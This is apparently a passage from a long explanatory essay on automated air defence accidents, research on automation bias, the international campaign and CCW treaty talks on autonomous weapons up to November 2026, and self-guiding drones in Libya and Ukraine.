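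The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.

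The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams of the Royal Air Force. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to engage early and to trust the system.

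Afterwards, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. This precaution failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley says that the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

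There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) names its pilot as Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The order meant to give the crews more time had become the order to fire, and they could now prevent a hit only by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

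The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. It also found that Patriot batteries could be "very much alone" because air defence systems shared much less information than planners assumed. The Army had set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. The panel estimated that the batteries' radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software misclassified one in a million of three million such observations, it would have produced three false targets, compared with the nine real missiles.

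Hawley was less surprised by the accidents because he had warned about the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. After the war, an investigator told him he had predicted everything that happened. He criticised the Army for cutting training after 1991 and for teaching crews to repeat fixed drills. The general who asked for his help described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

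### When to trust the screen

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread or misreported data that were largely correct, while the Patriot crews trusted data that were wrong. An instruction to trust the computer might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews had such an instruction and followed it. Telling crews to doubt their screens could prevent another accident like the Tornado's but cause another like Flight 655's, unless the crews have some way to find out when the screens are wrong.

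The division is not clean, since the reused track number and the stray IFF signal were also faults in the *Vincennes*'s equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software contributed to both accidents. This helps explain why four large screens could leave out the altitude of an approaching aircraft, and why Patriot's criteria described every anti-radiation missile in the world instead of only those Iraq might have.

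Crews have made similar mistakes since. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated features in air defence systems, also covers the shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, which killed 176 people. Iranian investigators said that a missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator trusted the false bearing and fired without waiting for approval.

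### How much does a supervisor help?

People who defend automatic weapons often point to the operator on the loop, who can stop a mistaken attack. This protection depends on how often the operator overrules the machine when it is wrong. Suppose the software labels 100 friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. An operator who checks each one independently and is right nine times out of ten would let about ten be shot down, while one who defers to the machine two times out of three would let about 67 be shot down.

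Experiments on automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, suggest that the second figure is not absurd. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested for this bias in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They briefly showed volunteers a series of aerial pictures, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then showed one picture again without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot gave an answer that the researchers had chosen at random, and the volunteers could change their own answers before deciding whether to fire a missile.

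When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. They were right about 70 per cent of the time before hearing the robot and about half the time afterwards. Some of this deference was reasonable, because they did not know the advice was random. If two observers are each right 70 per cent of the time and they disagree, either is equally likely to be correct. That would justify changing an answer about half the time, but the volunteers did so more often. They were also relying on a fleeting memory, whereas a Patriot crew can sometimes look for other evidence.

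Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The result gives some support to Hawley's demand for expert crews. It also suggests that a short course might make operators trust a system more without helping them spot its errors, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

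Adding another person may not help either. In a 2000 study that followed their 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but didn't help them catch unreported events. In another experiment, people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

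These volunteers were all civilians or students, and waiting did not put their lives at risk. A Patriot crew may die if it wrongly rejects a warning, so it has a strong reason to fire. It also has a reason to check carefully before killing a friendly pilot, but checking requires time and a second source of information. The Tornado's crew died because the people supervising the computer had about a minute and almost no information from other sources.

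### Defending ships and troops in time

The strongest argument for these systems is that nobody could stop many attacks by hand. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The Board called the defence a "substantial success" and criticised the shootdowns in the same report.

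Hawley also accepts that defending against some attacks requires a high degree of automation. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only eight. Close supervision can be dangerous in such an attack, because a crew that trusts the system too little may keep it from firing in time.

Ships have a similar problem at close range. The *Stark* carried a Phalanx when the Iraqi missiles hit it in 1987, but the gun was on standby and never fired. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired at ships in the Red Sea. American officials said the missile had come within about a mile of the ship and was only seconds away.

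Supporters of automation can even cite Flight 655. One rule in the *Vincennes*'s computer automatically labelled an aircraft an assumed enemy only if it was above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The airliner was far too low and slow, so a computer using that rule alone would not have labelled it an enemy. But people choose the rules, and a computer programmed to fire at any aircraft from Iran that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would also have shot the airliner down.

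After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This would have protected friendly pilots from another false track. Hawley writes that it also made Patriot ineffective, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Fortunately for the troops the batteries were defending, there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot down.

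## The campaign for a ban and the treaty talks, 2007 to 2026

After the Patriot accidents, the American and British armed forces looked for better ways to supervise their air defences. In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield known to British viewers as a judge on the television contest *Robot Wars*, warned in The Guardian that several countries planned to let robots decide whom to kill. He called for international rules before that happened. He objected specifically to the military plans he had read, because they relied on machines that could tell a fighter from a civilian, and nobody in his field knew how to build one.

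### How the campaign formed

In September 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics. Human Rights Watch brought their cause a much larger audience in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The two organizations asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them, as members of the CCW had done with blinding lasers in 1995.

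Human Rights Watch wrote that such weapons did not yet exist. It treated the Phalanx gun and similar defences as "automatic" forerunners, although the Phalanx fits the definitions that the Pentagon and the ICRC now use. Campaigners have since moved away from a ban on all autonomous weapons. According to Anews, by 2026 they wanted to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty could allow a ship's gun that fires only at missiles to stay in service.

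The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013, with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. One of its founders was Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. The coalition had 75 member organisations in 32 countries by 2018, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. It had more than 300 member organisations by November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

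AI researchers joined the campaign for a ban in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, and the number of researchers later passed 3,000. The signatories accepted that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, but predicted that if one major power went ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow. The weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army and soon for terrorists. Two years later, Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots* to illustrate this warning.

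### Can a machine apply the law of war?

Sharkey originally objected that a robot cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. The law defines a civilian mainly as a person who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little to work with, and soldiers fill the gap with common sense. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards her two children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can understand her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

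Attackers must also refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The two have no common unit, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied that machines need only behave better than soldiers, who often behave badly. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians. A robot has no fear or wish for revenge, and it can hold its fire even when that risks its destruction, which nobody can fairly demand of a soldier. Arkin also expected a robot to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the error that Navy specialists suspected on the *Vincennes*.

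With money from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a robot's decision to attack against a list of rules before the weapon can fire. It allows the shot only if at least one rule requires it and none prohibits it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries.

The simulation supplied the facts that are hardest to obtain in war, namely that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. If the robot's cameras and software mistake a farmer for a fighter, the governor will apply the rule for fighters to him. Arkin did not claim that anyone had solved this problem, and he supported a moratorium until robots could meet his standard.

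Even a robot that met the standard could do more harm than soldiers if armies used it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly attack 5 per cent of the civilians they encounter and robots 2 per cent. Soldiers who encounter 1,000 civilians would attack 50 of them, while robots cheap enough to be used more widely might encounter 10,000 and attack 200.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, gave a different reply, arguing that a weapon that cannot recognise civilians is still lawful where there are none, such as in open sea or desert. If he is right, Sharkey's objection supports limits on where and how armies use these weapons, but a complete ban only on those that nobody could use lawfully anywhere. The ICRC's proposal is similar in that it would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict most others, but it would also prohibit all those that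 target people.

### Who answers for the deaths?

Sparrow published his objection in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who would be guilty of the war crime. The programmers might have warned that a machine that learns could act unpredictably. The commander did not order the attack and could not have foreseen it. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought a war could be just only if someone could be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such a machine would be wrong.

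Critics reply that the commander chose to release a weapon whose behaviour he could not predict, so it is fair to hold him responsible for that choice. Sparrow had considered this objection and accepted that commanders take responsibility for artillery shells that go astray, but he thought it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a machine that makes its own choices.

The critics have the stronger argument when the danger is known. An officer who sends an untested drone over a refugee camp is reckless whatever the drone then does. The difficulty remains when a weapon has passed every test but kills the wrong people once in 100,000 flights. Courts usually require intent, or something close to it, to convict anyone of a war crime, and nobody would have intended those deaths.

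In 2019 members of the CCW agreed on the principle that people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons, because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that they reaffirmed this in 2021. The agreement does not specify which people are responsible, and neither did Samuel's principle in 1960. Leaving the decision to a human also would not guarantee that anyone is held accountable for the deaths. People made every decision on the *Vincennes*, and the investigation found none of them at fault.

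### Death by machine and human dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked governments in 2013 to pause the development of autonomous weapons while they discussed them. He argued that the decision to kill a person should come from another person who understands what it means, and that a machine matching sensor readings to a target profile treats the victim as an object to remove. Asaro had made a similar argument in 2012.

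Defenders of the weapons answer that war seldom allows its victims such consideration. The crews who bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail never saw the people they killed, and a gunner firing a shell from 20 kilometres away knows only a map reference. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz has pointed out that death at the hands of a soldier can be as degrading as any other. Amanda Sharkey, a robotics researcher at Sheffield who opposes the weapons, warned in 2019 that "dignity" has several meanings and that campaigners should not rely on it alone.

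Asaro and Heyns can reply that an artillery officer at least decided to attack those people in that place, even if he never saw them. They can add that the cruelty of older weapons is a poor reason to accept a new one.

The dignity objection differs from Sharkey's because no improvement in the machine can remove it. Suppose a drone would kill two civilians on a mission in which soldiers would kill five. Anyone who thinks machines must never kill people has to send the soldiers and accept three more deaths. Treating dignity as one consideration among several allows the drone to be used, but leaves no argument for a complete ban.

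### Mass killing and escalation

Sharkey, Sparrow and Heyns were mainly concerned with what one machine might do to one person. The open letter of 2015 was about how many machines an attacker could use, since an attacker who needs no pilots can use as many drones as he can buy. Russell later made the same argument against Paul Scharre. Ahead of the 2026 talks, Anews reported a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people.

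Another worry is an accidental "flash war" of the kind Klare described. In 2017, Altmann and the German political scientist Frank Sauer compared this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices collapsed within minutes. Suppose two countries patrol a border with armed drones. One side's drones fire at anything within two kilometres, and the other side's return fire. A gust carries one drone across the border, and both patrols are fighting before an officer has looked at a screen. This would be harder to correct than a flash crash, because stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades, while an attack can't be undone.

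A government may also be more willing to start a war if its own soldiers stay at home. Opponents of the electronic battlefield in Vietnam had a similar fear. A 2025 UN resolution, quoted in Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" as one concern.

Horowitz replies that armies already have good reason to avoid weapons they cannot control, since a drone that starts an unwanted war does not help the general who sent it. This is true in peacetime, but a general who thinks he is losing, or who fears that the enemy's machines will react faster, may take the risk. Scharre reasonably doubts that a treaty would stop terrorists, but it could still stop companies from selling such drones by the hundred thousand, and few armed groups could build that many themselves.

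A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone may become autonomous with a change of software. A treaty might therefore have to rely on records of how armies test and use their weapons, and few armies would willingly show those records to inspectors.

### Why everyone likes "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It drew support because it let diplomats discuss what people should do without first agreeing on what counts as autonomy. It is also hard to oppose, since no government wants to argue that human control should be meaningless. Human Rights Watch (2022) based its proposed treaty on the phrase. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack such control and those that target people, and would impose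 positive duties for all others.

The phrase has kept its support partly because people understand it differently. Three readings, applied to invented examples, give different answers.

| What control requires | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Drone that hunts tanks for 20 minutes in an empty valley | Target that software recommends and an officer approves in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | No | No | Yes |
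| A person limits the targets, area and time | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the software has such limits |
| A person has time and evidence to judge each attack | No | No | No |

Requiring approval for each attack would rule out a gun that has protected sailors for decades, but would still allow an officer to approve targets without thinking. Requiring only limits on the area and time would allow both. Keeping the gun while preventing thoughtless approval would take a more complicated rule, such as one requiring more human judgement where civilians are present.

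American officials have avoided the word "control" and prefer "human judgment". They argue that a weapon can carry out a commander's intention without anyone steering it. The expert group in Geneva tried to combine the two terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded that one delegation at a discussion early in 2026 wanted to prohibit any system that allowed for neither this nor meaningful human control.

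That September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the compromise draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency. The requirement would have given the phrase a definite meaning in at least one situation.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, though it had been preparing the policy for more than a year. Scharre led the group that drafted it. The directive requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area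 its commander intended, or stop and request instructions.

Senior Pentagon officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 revision kept the review process and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

The directive does not prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon, including those that select people as targets. It does not require a person in the loop either, and the "appropriate" human judgement it calls for can be very little when a missile is five seconds away. Its main effect is to require several officials to approve a weapon before anyone uses it. In December 2024 Congress also required the Pentagon to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

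The directive's definitions were still under discussion in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for an update. In April, the Pentagon had revised a separate document, its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg revealed the contents in June in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a story carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop and envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

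A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive has never required this, so a later secretary could drop the practice without changing the policy. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for the work, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

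### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

Members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a treaty, an agenda or a list of observers by objecting.

Consensus also lets a state that objects to a single paragraph block the adoption of all the others, even if it has agreed to them. The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

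Different states have used this power. Wareham named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of treaty negotiations in 2018. In 2021 the expert group failed to adopt a substantive report, largely because Russia, India and Cuba rejected most of the draft, according to SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2023 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* reports that this took up more than a day of the annual meeting and shut observers out of much of the discussion.

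The case for consensus is that it keeps the countries that make the weapons in the talks. A treaty that only Austria and New Zealand obey will not change what happens on a battlefield. But consensus also gives the weapon makers a veto, which leaves them little reason to compromise, particularly when the talks have no deadline. Human Rights Watch listed the lack of a deadline among the CCW's faults in 2022.

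Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and gives every member state a vote, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
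| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Further exchanges between states |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 resolution did not even arrange further consultations. The 2026 resolution asked for much more and won more votes. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States had supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, so its policy had changed along with its government.

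These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty when consensus talks fail, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, so its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

### Five days and a night in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026 with better prospects than earlier meetings. In September, the expert group had adopted its list of elements for an instrument. Before that, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments in 2023 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, when his term would end.

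Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations. According to a Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine, they wanted to finish within a year. A less ambitious plan would have allowed until 2028. About 100 states supported binding rules in some form.

Russia objected on the first morning to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda and moved most of the week's work into closed meetings. Russia's delegate promised his country's "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine, though they could not prove this.

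Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording through the last two days. His account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), describes these changes:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
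| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | To negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold adds that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. On Friday technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, so the delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs. A report from the news agency AFP, carried by HeadTopics, describes them huddled around Russia's representative before midnight and later whispering on a staircase.

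The mandate they adopted gives the expert group two years to work out the instrument and recommend its legal form, which may include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Most of the night's argument was about the word "negotiate", but the verb may matter less than it seemed. In 2019 a Russian-sponsored UN resolution set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention and could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The new CCW mandate neither commits the talks to producing a convention nor allows disputes to be settled by such a vote.

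Comparison with earlier mandates gives a fairer measure of progress. A 2021 draft already used the verb, but under it experts would only have had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as Reaching Critical Will reported at the time. From 2024 they had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have to produce the instrument itself. The talks are moving forward, but slowly enough that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had reason to tell reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

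### Who stopped the treaty, and why

Accounts of the night differ on who was to blame. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States and writes that they had been "chipping away" at the text together. The Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Meyer said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia.

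These accounts are consistent, because disrupting the meeting and opposing a binding treaty are different things. Russia held up the meeting and refused to accept the word "negotiate". The United States disrupted the week less, but it did not want a binding treaty either. It had proposed spending five years on agreeing a mandate, an idea that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Without Russia, the conference might have agreed to negotiate something, but a treaty would still have faced powerful opponents.

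Russia argues that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the CCW's expert group the best forum because it should keep "a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and the legitimate defense interests of States". The ministry also valued the group's practice of deciding by consensus, which gives Russia a say in that balance.

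American officials have pointed to possible benefits of the weapons, such as greater precision, according to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași*. At the 2021 conference they preferred a non-binding text, which they said would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. The targeting doctrine of 2026 also cites the fear that rivals will move first. Israel's delegates argued in earlier rounds that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the law better than soldiers, the same argument Arkin made in reply to Sharkey. They urged others to keep an open mind.

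States agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree over whether its general rules are enough. Those rules already prohibited unnecessary suffering before 1995, yet states still banned blinding lasers by name, which left less room for argument about a particular device. A specific ban could do the same for drones that hunt people. But governments gave up very little when they banned blinding lasers, and the United States and Russia expect autonomous weapons to matter a great deal.

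Some campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 did. The landmine treaty influenced even countries that stayed out, and the United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades. The example has become less encouraging since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had never signed it.

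## Drones that find their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

In May 2021, during the eighth year of the treaty talks in Geneva, news sites reported that an autonomous drone might have killed people for the first time, in the civil war in Libya. Their source was a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. Those sentences did not establish the main facts. Better evidence has since come from Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's radios, which gives them reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

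### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small loitering munition with four rotors. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself using a camera. Turkey supported the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, whose forces went on the offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's troops in March 2020.

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for law students, reproduces the panel's account. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

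But a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one at the time, and because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which kind of weapon hit which convoy. The panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. James Vincent of the technology site The Verge took the "significant casualties" in its next paragraph to mean Haftar's troops, but the phrase follows a reference to their Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and seems to describe losses among those. The government's forces were also firing heavy guns and rockets, so Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

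David Hambling and Zachary Kallenborn were the first to report on the passage, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Kallenborn wrote that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case of an AI weapon doing so. Later reporters mostly kept an "if" or a "may" somewhere, but their headlines and opening lines were bolder. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) is typical. Gizmodo Australia (2021) reported that a drone had hunted human targets "without its handlers' say-so", which the panel had not written. WRVO attributed the claim to the UN in the headline of *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), then explained in the article that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. Lawyers read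 the passage just as cautiously in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

STM's own statements don't settle the matter. The company advertised machine learning that could deal with "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", but in June 2021 its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. A company has reason to exaggerate its drone's independence to buyers and to play it down when reporters are writing about killer robots. As with a ship's gun, the wreckage would not have shown whether anyone was in control.

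The Harpy had been able to find and attack radars by itself for decades, so an autonomous attack would not have been the first. Kallenborn was more worried about the kind of target. He said that a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar, but software that recognises people in pictures might mistake the child for a soldier.

### Why jamming favours software

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signal with noise, and it works best at close range because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a pilot 10 kilometres away and a jammer 100 metres away transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. A jammer mounted on the target is therefore most likely to break the link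 in the last seconds before the hit. Hills and trees can also block the signal in those seconds, because the drone drops out of the pilot's line of sight as it descends.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. He found these drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). In an essay for War on the Rocks, he wrote that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit their target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team called off in advance because of jamming, weather or faults.

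An army can also protect the link. Since 2024 both sides have used drones that unroll an optical cable behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a Ukrainian officer says that his unit fitted its long-range drones with Starlink satellite terminals. Both methods keep a pilot in control to the end, but every drone needs a pilot.

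### Keeping hold of a target the pilot has chosen

With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the target. He flies the drone to within a few hundred metres of it and marks it on his screen. The software stores that part of the image and searches each new frame for the closest match. If the match drifts to the left, the drone steers left. This tracking doesn't use the radio link, so the drone continues towards the target if the link fails. The simplest software of this kind cannot recognise what it is following, since it only matches a pattern that a person has picked out.

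The defence publisher Janes reported in June 2024 that Ukraine was deploying drones that could complete an attack on a target selected beforehand. Russia has similar weapons. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 study from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that Russian developers began to mass-produce that May. The developers claim that it can strike by itself once an operator has chosen the target. Under the American directive, such weapons are semi-autonomous.

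The most quoted figures on their success come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). She found that drones able to steer themselves hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for other drones. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025), relied on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, so the figures are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment. Nobody has published a controlled trial. She also noted that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces sometimes expected a strike only within a "reasonable radius". Jajcay's count suggests that ordinary drones hit their targets somewhat more often than 10 to 20 per cent of the time,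 at least with a good team, which would make the improvement smaller.

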